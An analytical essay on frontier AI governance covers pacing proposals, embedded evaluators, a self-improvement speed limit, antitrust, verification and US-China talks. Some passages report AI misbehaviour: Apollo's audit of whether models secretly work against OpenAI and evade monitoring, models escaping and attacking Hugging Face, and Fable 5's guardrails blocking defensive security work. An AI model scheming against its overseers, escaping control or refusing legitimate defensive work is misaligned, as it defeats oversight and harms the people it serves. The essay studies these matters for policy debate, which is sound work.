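Three of Amodei's rivals responded within hours of the September essay. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. According to TheWrap, Hassabis said the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", though its details still needed work. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Only Altman made a specific promise, which covered the plan's first step.

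On 14 September, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he distinguished pacing from stopping and thought the older company frameworks had focused too much on finished models. OpenAI was now writing safety cases before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly. Altman also expected shared industry standards on misalignment and monitoring to improve safety.

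Amodei had also urged companies to set voluntary standards while Congress deliberated, so the two men agreed on much of the immediate work. But a safety case that OpenAI writes and judges for itself doesn't limit Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI can abandon the practice if a rival pulls ahead. Starting early is useful, but it doesn't change the incentives in the payoff table.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

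Embedded evaluators are meant to make rivals' promises to each other believable. If Heron's developer says it has slowed down, Egret's developer has no easy way to check. According to The New Indian Express, a data center training a successor model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes when seen from outside. An evaluator inside the company can look at the training runs and talk to the people in charge of them. Amodei wants these evaluators to check whether a company follows the practices it has announced, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check these things "at the level of nuts and bolts".

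He takes the idea from banking. Regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a big bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. Anthropic uses the same comparison but concedes that it is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A bank can't choose its examiner, who works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas an AI company chooses its evaluators and negotiates a contract with them. However, the evaluators may publish their conclusions, while American bank examiners' reports are confidential.

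The right to publish was the hardest part to negotiate. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Yet *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

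Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

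METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has set up two lower tiers, and organizations in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four requirements for an outside evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio's arrangement doesn't yet meet the last requirement, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

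OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's contract, a team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. The team will check whether training rewarded such behavior, whether tough tests bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

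These are substantial investigations, but they fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and that Transluce sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. OpenAI presented the agreements as satisfying the White House Accord. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks they plausibly do, but that they don't satisfy Altman's pledge. He hopes they are a pilot for something fuller. By the same standard, Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise but hasn't fully kept it, because METR's team can't routinely see how the models are built.

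In a separate project that began before the embedding program, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It reported in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of the conclusions but said the company had "redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He did not want to give competitors a guide to going faster. The redactions are a problem for scientists who want to check METR's reasoning, but they would matter less in a pacing agreement. Rivals would need to know whether Anthropic had kept to the limit, and METR could tell them that without revealing Anthropic's methods.

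### The five principles of November

Evaluators can report that a company is going too fast, but they can't make it slow down. On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which discusses what the law should require of every frontier developer.

The first of his five principles is risk assessment. Developers would have to write risk reports and have them independently audited, much as in Anthropic's June framework. Zvi supports this but thinks a reluctant company could satisfy almost any such rule with an empty document. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its own safety policy.

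The second is testing and auditing the models. The main labs already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test would change little for them unless a bad result had consequences. Under Anthropic's June framework, for example, an agency could restrict a model found to pose a catastrophic risk.

The third would make embedded evaluators compulsory. This would address the complaint that each company now sets its own terms, provided the law defined employee-like access precisely. The requirement would also cover companies whose chief executives welcomed Amodei's September plan without promising to admit evaluators.

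Amodei's fourth principle, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, is his most original. He calls it dangerous and ill-advised for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. He wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would stop the process from feeding on itself too quickly and give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

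The wait would have little effect at today's pace of development but a large one if development became much faster. Heron's developer could spend the 90 days working on the next model with the help of Heron's predecessor, so it would lose only part of that time. If AI could produce a successor in a week, however, the wait would take up 90 of every 97 days, and no more than about four generations a year could each help to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow about five.

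Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow about 17 on the same assumption. Häggström considers this hopelessly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks, while the proposed law's 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The law could therefore provide roughly the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September, which Anthropic's voluntary wait is too short to do. Amodei describes that wait as an experiment that the company may lengthen.

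A legal speed limit would need careful definitions. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, a company might divide one large improvement into several small updates and argue that none of them counted. Anthropic exempts safety research from its own wait, but such research often also makes a model more capable. For example, a method that makes Heron follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. An inspector who saw only the finished model could not tell how the company had used Heron during the wait, so enforcement would depend heavily on the evaluators inside the company.

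If Congress adopted this principle, it would also close a gap in Anthropic's June framework, which did not make clear whether the agency could act on internal use. The speed limit applies directly to internal use. Heron's developer could sell the model to customers on the first day but would still have to keep it from its own capability researchers.

Amodei's fifth principle is pacing the frontier of AI as a whole. In September he defined pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it. This goes beyond the speed limit, because a company could obey the 90-day wait and still make a sudden leap by training a much larger model. Pacing is also harder to turn into a rule than a 90-day wait, because a general limit on progress requires an agreed way to measure capability.

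Amodei attached two conditions that move him further from OpenAI. He wants a federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. His position on state laws is closer to the "floor preemption" in Trahan's outline than to Anthropic's own position in June.

He also announced or described several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for Congress:

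- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on improving the capabilities of later models.
- Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
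- It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.
- It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic made these decisions alone and can reverse them without anyone else's agreement.

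### What rivals may lawfully agree

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", without considering any justification. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, because competitors who produce less can usually charge more. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the same form, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

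The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Felstead's analysis suggests the following ranking.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | The companies have no agreement |
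| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain | One company's failed test can still restrict another's output |
| The companies formally agree to pause | High | A court may treat it as an output restriction, illegal per se |
| A law requires the pause | Low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

An arrangement to slow down together becomes legally riskier as it becomes more effective. To trust each other, Heron's and Egret's developers would want written commitments, notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating. Each of these would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

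The companies could not rely on good intentions as a defense either. An association of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because such bidding would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because the catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. A promise of leniency from the Justice Department would not remove that risk, because customers and state attorneys general can also sue.

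Much useful cooperation is probably lawful. Anthropic can delay its own training, publish its reasons and hope that others follow. Companies that share testing methods or a common format for incident reports don't limit anyone's output, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning should face fairly little legal risk if it only publishes tests and certifies auditors. The risk would be greater if its members promised one another not to release any model that failed. Even matching announcements could be risky if they followed private talks, since a court can infer an agreement from the companies' conduct.

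Altman was therefore right that OpenAI could begin without an exemption, but only as long as it acted alone or cooperated only on standards. But rivals would come close to the formal pause agreement in the table if they committed, without a law requiring it, to stay below the common capability limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November.

An exemption would let the companies make enforceable promises. If they signed a contract with a penalty worth two points in the payoff table, racing ahead alone would be worth 2 instead of 4, and each company would do better by slowing down as long as the other did. But companies could use such a contract to keep prices high or to hold back a new competitor in the name of safety. Felstead therefore wants a narrow mechanism with conditions, not a general exemption for AI companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have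 opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and he suggests that they explain when courts might judge a pause under the rule of reason.

Legislation would solve more of the problem than an exemption, which would only let willing companies cooperate. If Congress imposed the 60-to-90-day wait on every frontier developer, the companies would need neither a contract nor an exemption for that part of Amodei's plan. Meta, which did not respond when TheWrap asked about the plan, could refuse to sign a contract and keep racing, but it would have to obey a statute.

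## An international gatekeeper and the problem of China

An American law would apply to Meta but not to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all accept that national rules are not enough, but differ on how to extend them abroad.

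### Who could refuse a model

In 2024 Altman wanted a US-led coalition to keep ahead of authoritarian governments, and Fortune (2024) listed export controls among his proposed tools. By the summer of 2026 he was arguing that no single country should dominate AI. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that in June he suggested an international forum to the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. He described the forum in the Financial Times in July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), which quotes him, it would set standards, assess models' abilities and risks impartially, and share the technology with countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". It could also act as "a governance mechanism over the labs".

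The forum could withhold certification, which is the closest it would come to refusing a model. Axios says the forum would certify both countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. A country that ignored the forum could lose access to American models, and its companies could lose customers in member countries. That would be a serious loss for a country with no frontier developer of its own, but much less of one for China. A US-led forum could also hardly cut Americans off from American models. The forum would therefore have the least leverage over China and the United States, where it matters most.

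Altman's position on domestic regulation creates another problem. If the forum judged Heron unsafe, an American authority would have to keep it off the American market, and OpenAI's June blueprint gives CAISI no power to do so. Tom Wheeler, writing for Brookings, argues that international standards work when somebody enforces them. National regulators impose the Basel Committee's capital rules on banks, and a country that fails the Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering standards can be blacklisted, which damages its access to finance. An AI forum could copy either method, but the first would need national regulators with the power to block models.

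Hassabis would rely on the size of the American market. Once his Standards Body's tests became compulsory, it could bar any model that failed, foreign or domestic, from the United States, and he hopes other countries would adopt its standards. A government that ignored the body could still allow a failed model at home, but the developer would lose its American customers. This threat is much weaker against a company that gives away its model's weights than against one that sells access, because anyone abroad can still download the weights.

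Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to negotiate with China while keeping their controls on chip exports, and he does not propose an international gatekeeper. According to The New Indian Express, his September essay describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. Under such a treaty, each government would restrain its own companies, so only Washington could refuse Heron and only Beijing could refuse a Chinese model. If one side cheated, the other could stop complying, but the United States could not threaten to cut off advanced chips because, under Amodei's plan, it would already be withholding them.

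### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the most common model for an international AI body, and Altman cites it along with aviation and financial standards. It began work while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, which supports his point that rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology. But both countries were members from the start, whereas OpenAI's Lehane told reporters at the G7 that the AI forum would help "democratic countries" work together, which would leave out China.

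Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to build them and must declare all their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors check the declarations by weighing material, sealing containers, installing cameras and wiping surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium. They aim to notice quickly if about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. In return, these countries get help with civilian nuclear power, much as members of Altman's forum would get access to AI.

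If IAEA inspectors find a violation, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. The agency itself can't enter a plant by force, close it or punish a government. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency with the same powers could announce that Heron's developer had broken a limit, but the developer could carry on unless a government stopped it.

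A deeper flaw in the comparison is that the IAEA was built mainly to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas an agreement to pace AI would have to put inspectors in the leading countries first. The five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites that they choose to offer.

### Why a training run is hard to inspect

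A bomb program needs unusual material, whereas a frontier model needs chips and electricity that companies also use for ordinary business. A thief can also copy a finished model, unlike plutonium. The New Indian Express draws a lesson from the 1963 test ban treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but they cannot measure how much a model is contributing to its successor.

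Inspectors could count chips, however, and large training runs need a lot of them. Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every run above 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, and that one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A run at that threshold would need 10¹¹ seconds of chip time, which is more than three years on 1,000 chips but about 12 days on 100,000. Inspectors could therefore mostly ignore small data centers, but an inspector who visited a large one once a month could miss a whole run. Monitoring would have to be almost continuous, but only at a limited number of sites.

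Most of those sites would be in the United States and China. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN panel's figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have suggested several ways to check what those computers are doing, and a treaty would probably need to combine them.

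| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where the large data centers are | Training looks the same as ordinary use |
| A register that follows each chip from the factory | How much computing power each country has | Misses smuggled chips and doesn't show who rents the others |
| Chips that report their location or workload | Whether a known site is training a large model | Each side may suspect the chips of spying |
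| Training records that inspectors test by repeating small parts of the run | Whether a developer described a declared run truthfully | Says nothing about a hidden run |
| Outside inspectors in the companies | How staff use a model in research | Could expose commercial and military secrets |

A chip register would start with large gaps. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that smuggling and export-control loopholes suggested that vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. Chinese companies can also rent the best American chips remotely from data centers in Southeast Asia, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. Beijing has avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chip to develop its own industry, so monitoring technology built into American chips would cover a shrinking share of the chips China uses.

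Counting chips would also miss some progress, because better training methods get the same ability from fewer operations and developers can save effort through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Amodei's speed limit would need inspectors inside the companies even if the count were perfect. A full pause is a more ambitious agreement than a speed limit but might be easier to verify, because inspectors would only have to detect a large training run, without judging how much an earlier model had helped with it.

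These are reasons to develop verification tools before anyone needs them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the United States speed up work on technology that would let governments that distrust each other verify an agreement. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) argues that a slowdown should come first, to allow time to build verification. Each side would then have to trust the other to slow down before either could check.

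### The hotline, the Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. In November 2024 they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Neither could easily verify the other's compliance, but neither had to give up anything it wanted. Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI emergencies. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, a government could use it to warn of a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or to explain that one of its own AIs had done something that looked like an attack.

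After the summit, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out their statements side by side, whose wording is almost identical except that the White House writes "SI" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments made no formal AI agreement beyond this.

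The channel could be valuable in an emergency. If Heron escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly explain that no official had ordered the attack, and Beijing might not retaliate. But the announcement does not oblige either government to report a training run or delay a model. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, also includes the companies. The developers who signed promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build ways to shut them down. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar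 la seguridad* (2026) also describes plans for a common evaluation framework and a public collection of test results.

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) counted six countries among the Paris Call's signatories, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that France's Mistral AI signed and that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. A shutdown mechanism is useful to a gatekeeper, but the Call lets each company decide when to use its own.

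British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, at the summit of the G20 group of major economies in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four aims: people stay in control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

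The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the two governments missing from the Paris Call. But it is likely to be slow and vague, since every member would have to accept the text. Burnham said the world couldn't wait for the 2027 summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute had just told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

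American support is uncertain. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts that remark with Burnham's plan. Reuters reports that by early November Trump had told reporters he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. Associated Press also reports that CAISI receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Britain may therefore end up writing many of the tests that American companies face abroad.

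Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to base in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is more to promote cooperation on innovation than to restrain AI. It could still weaken Altman's forum, because a country that lost access to American models for breaking the rules could turn to Chinese models and a Chinese-led organization.

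### What China has said about pacing

The Chinese government objected mostly to what Amodei's September essay said about China. He had written that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the world and that the United States should keep restricting chip sales. According to the Korea Times, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Tom's Hardware reports that China has also suggested that a joint slowdown could be used to hold back its developers.

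Despite these objections, Beijing does see some danger in AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote the day after Amodei's essay appeared that powerful AI could help hostile forces find software flaws on a large scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure. His examples were American companies' models, so he was describing a threat from abroad more than a loss of control at home. Xi came closer to the Western safety debate in Washington, where he said AI development must remain "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi's remarks neither confirmed Trump's account of China's position nor endorsed a slowdown.

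Chinese developers have taken a smaller part in the public argument. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The signatories, most of them Western companies, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. They did not promise to pace development. The commitments also have the same weakness as the Western companies' own frameworks, which is that each company sets its own thresholds.

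### Whether slowing down gives China the lead

Trump objects to a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). If the United States slowed and China did not, China could take the lead, and the world would face the same dangers from a government that Americans trust less. Amodei shares this fear but argues that a country with a large enough lead can give up some of it for safety. He therefore wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" by tightening chip controls, stopping smuggling and preventing unauthorized distillation. Anthropic takes the same position in a policy paper on AI in 2028, where it calls computing power the most important ingredient in frontier models.

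If American developers slow down and Chinese developers do not, the time gained before China takes the lead equals the original American lead, however much the Americans slow. Suppose the Americans are six months ahead and halve their speed. After a year they have made six months' progress and the Chinese twelve, so the two are level. At full speed the Americans would have reached that point in six months, so slowing down has delayed it by six. If the Americans stopped completely, China would catch up in six months, and the delay would be the same.

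Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones in December. The gap between unreleased models could be larger. But if three months is roughly right, the United States could gain only about three months by slowing down alone, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. His reply to Trump is sound within limits, but it justifies Anthropic's six-week training delay better than it justifies a long national slowdown.

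The calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, a slower American release schedule would slow them too, and the United States would gain more time. American security agencies have accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry calls the claims groundless and says the technique is common in the industry. If the agencies are right, China would gain less from an American slowdown, which would weaken Trump's argument.

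Extending the lead would also give more time, and Fist and colleagues recommend it partly to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. But US policy is looser than Amodei advocates. NDTV reports that Trump has been open to selling China some advanced chips and has held back from tougher action on smuggling, partly because China could restrict the rare earths that American weapons makers need.

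A larger lead might also make China less willing to negotiate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how Beijing would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei seeks. In one case of the mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to The New Indian Express, the laggard in that model stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it gets fewer chips. That is a reason to share evidence of incidents with Beijing. Amodei's essay spends one sentence on such sharing and three paragraphs on chips. A 2025 Lawfare article argued that a truce makes more sense the closer two rivals are, since both would then get powerful AI at about the same time and neither would have to fear a sudden loss of security.

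The agreements on Amodei's list would affect the rivalry differently. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would leave China's position unchanged, so Beijing could accept it while still trying to catch up. A speed limit would hold both countries to the same rate and preserve the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) concludes that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Washington could instead offer to relax the chip controls in exchange for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep those controls even if China cooperates.

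## The case against any single gatekeeper

A treaty between the United States and China would let two governments decide how fast AI may advance. Many technology companies consider such control dangerous in itself, whether a government, an industry body or a rival company holds it. They argued this most forcefully in July 2026, when American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

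The model behind the alarm was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Its performance approached that of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). News Anyway reports that Moonshot launched it on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, letting anyone download a rival to the products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, more than 200 startups told the administration on 22 July that restricting foreign models could weaken the startups and give the AI giants a monopoly. Two days later, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter.

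### What the signatories want

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrowly targeted laws against unlawful copying.

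By 3 August more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, including Amazon, Mistral and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Google and OpenAI joined within days of publication. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The case is partly economic. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers keeps control of its data, can adapt the model to its work and doesn't have to worry about a supplier raising the price. The signatories also argue that openness improves security. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models. Outside researchers can examine an open model for flaws that only the developer might see in a closed one. If an economy relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

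The Hugging Face incident is a good example of the risk of depending on a single gatekeeper. When OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company's staff first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5. The model's guardrails could not identify the work as defensive, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and contained the attack quickly. Anthropic could prevent a repeat by vetting defenders in advance, but defenders would still need its approval.

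### The gatekeeper's power

Advocates of strict control expect AI to become very powerful. If they are right, whoever decides which models people may use will have great influence over business, science and defense. Opponents of a single gatekeeper therefore argue that people should worry more about who controls AI the more dangerous it is.

Mark Zuckerberg developed this argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on 10 August. He asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or everyone will have it as a tool. He finds it "inherently problematic" to believe that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe (Fortune, 2026). He writes that history gives little support to the hope that an absolute power will provide for humanity. TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026) reports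 that he is also worried about "government tyranny" over AI. Moving the decision from a company to a government agency would therefore not remove his concern.

A single gatekeeper could do harm without abusing its power. If an agency approves a model that causes a disaster, everyone will know whom to blame, but hardly anyone will notice if it refuses a model that would have helped find a cure. Its officials therefore have a reason to refuse too often, and no one else can correct their mistakes if only they can approve models.

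Open weights offer some protection because their developer can't take them back. In June the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. A company running an open model on its own servers could not lose it that way, although a law could forbid the company to use it. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says he thinks the letter was clearly meant to counter any government instinct to ban open models in the name of safety, and he calls concern about such a ban reasonable after what happened to Fable 5.

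Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in this argument, but some of his opponents accept it. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, called his essay self-serving but agreed that open-source AI is vital for preventing a future in which oligarchs control everything.

But open weights spread the use of AI much more widely than the ability to build it. Few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, and each decides whether to publish the result. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as nearly 90 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Most users would have to rent computers from a cloud company, which could refuse to serve them.

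A more serious problem with having no common gatekeeper is that the least cautious developer decides for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a model whose weights would be catastrophic to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Dividing power among several people is a good protection when one can undo another's mistake, but nobody can recall published weights.

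### Altman's distinction between misuse and catastrophe

Altman presents the choice as "AI authoritarianism or liberty". He said on the podcast *Relentless* that it would be very bad if a single company or government controlled AI, and that humanity has always lost in the long term by trading liberty for safety. News Anyway notes the tension between these remarks and OpenAI's practice of keeping its leading models closed. The historical claim is also too sweeping, since airliner certification restricts liberty for safety and few passengers would want to do without it. On 23 August he told another podcaster that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

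Altman was more careful in an October interview with Politico's newsletter *Decoded*. The Free Press Journal's *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits* reports that he said the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to decide how to use it. He would reject restrictions on the technology even if they guaranteed no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he expects good uses to outnumber bad ones by orders of magnitude. He treats catastrophe separately and would not tolerate a real danger of people losing control of AI.

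This distinction is sensible. A society can weigh scams against benefits because it can recover from scams, but it may not recover from a catastrophe. Altman and Anthropic differ less on this point than he suggested when he spoke of "a lot of daylight" between them, because Anthropic's proposed agency would also deal only with catastrophic dangers and would leave ordinary fraud to other laws. Altman also rejected the idea that one San Francisco lab should control AI and distribute its benefits. Anthropic has not proposed that, and under its framework the agency could restrict Anthropic's own models.

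The distinction is harder to apply to a particular model. Heron's ability to find software flaws could help a thief empty bank accounts or a saboteur shut off a city's water. Somebody has to judge before release whether such sabotage is likely enough to matter, and under OpenAI's June blueprint that would be the developer.

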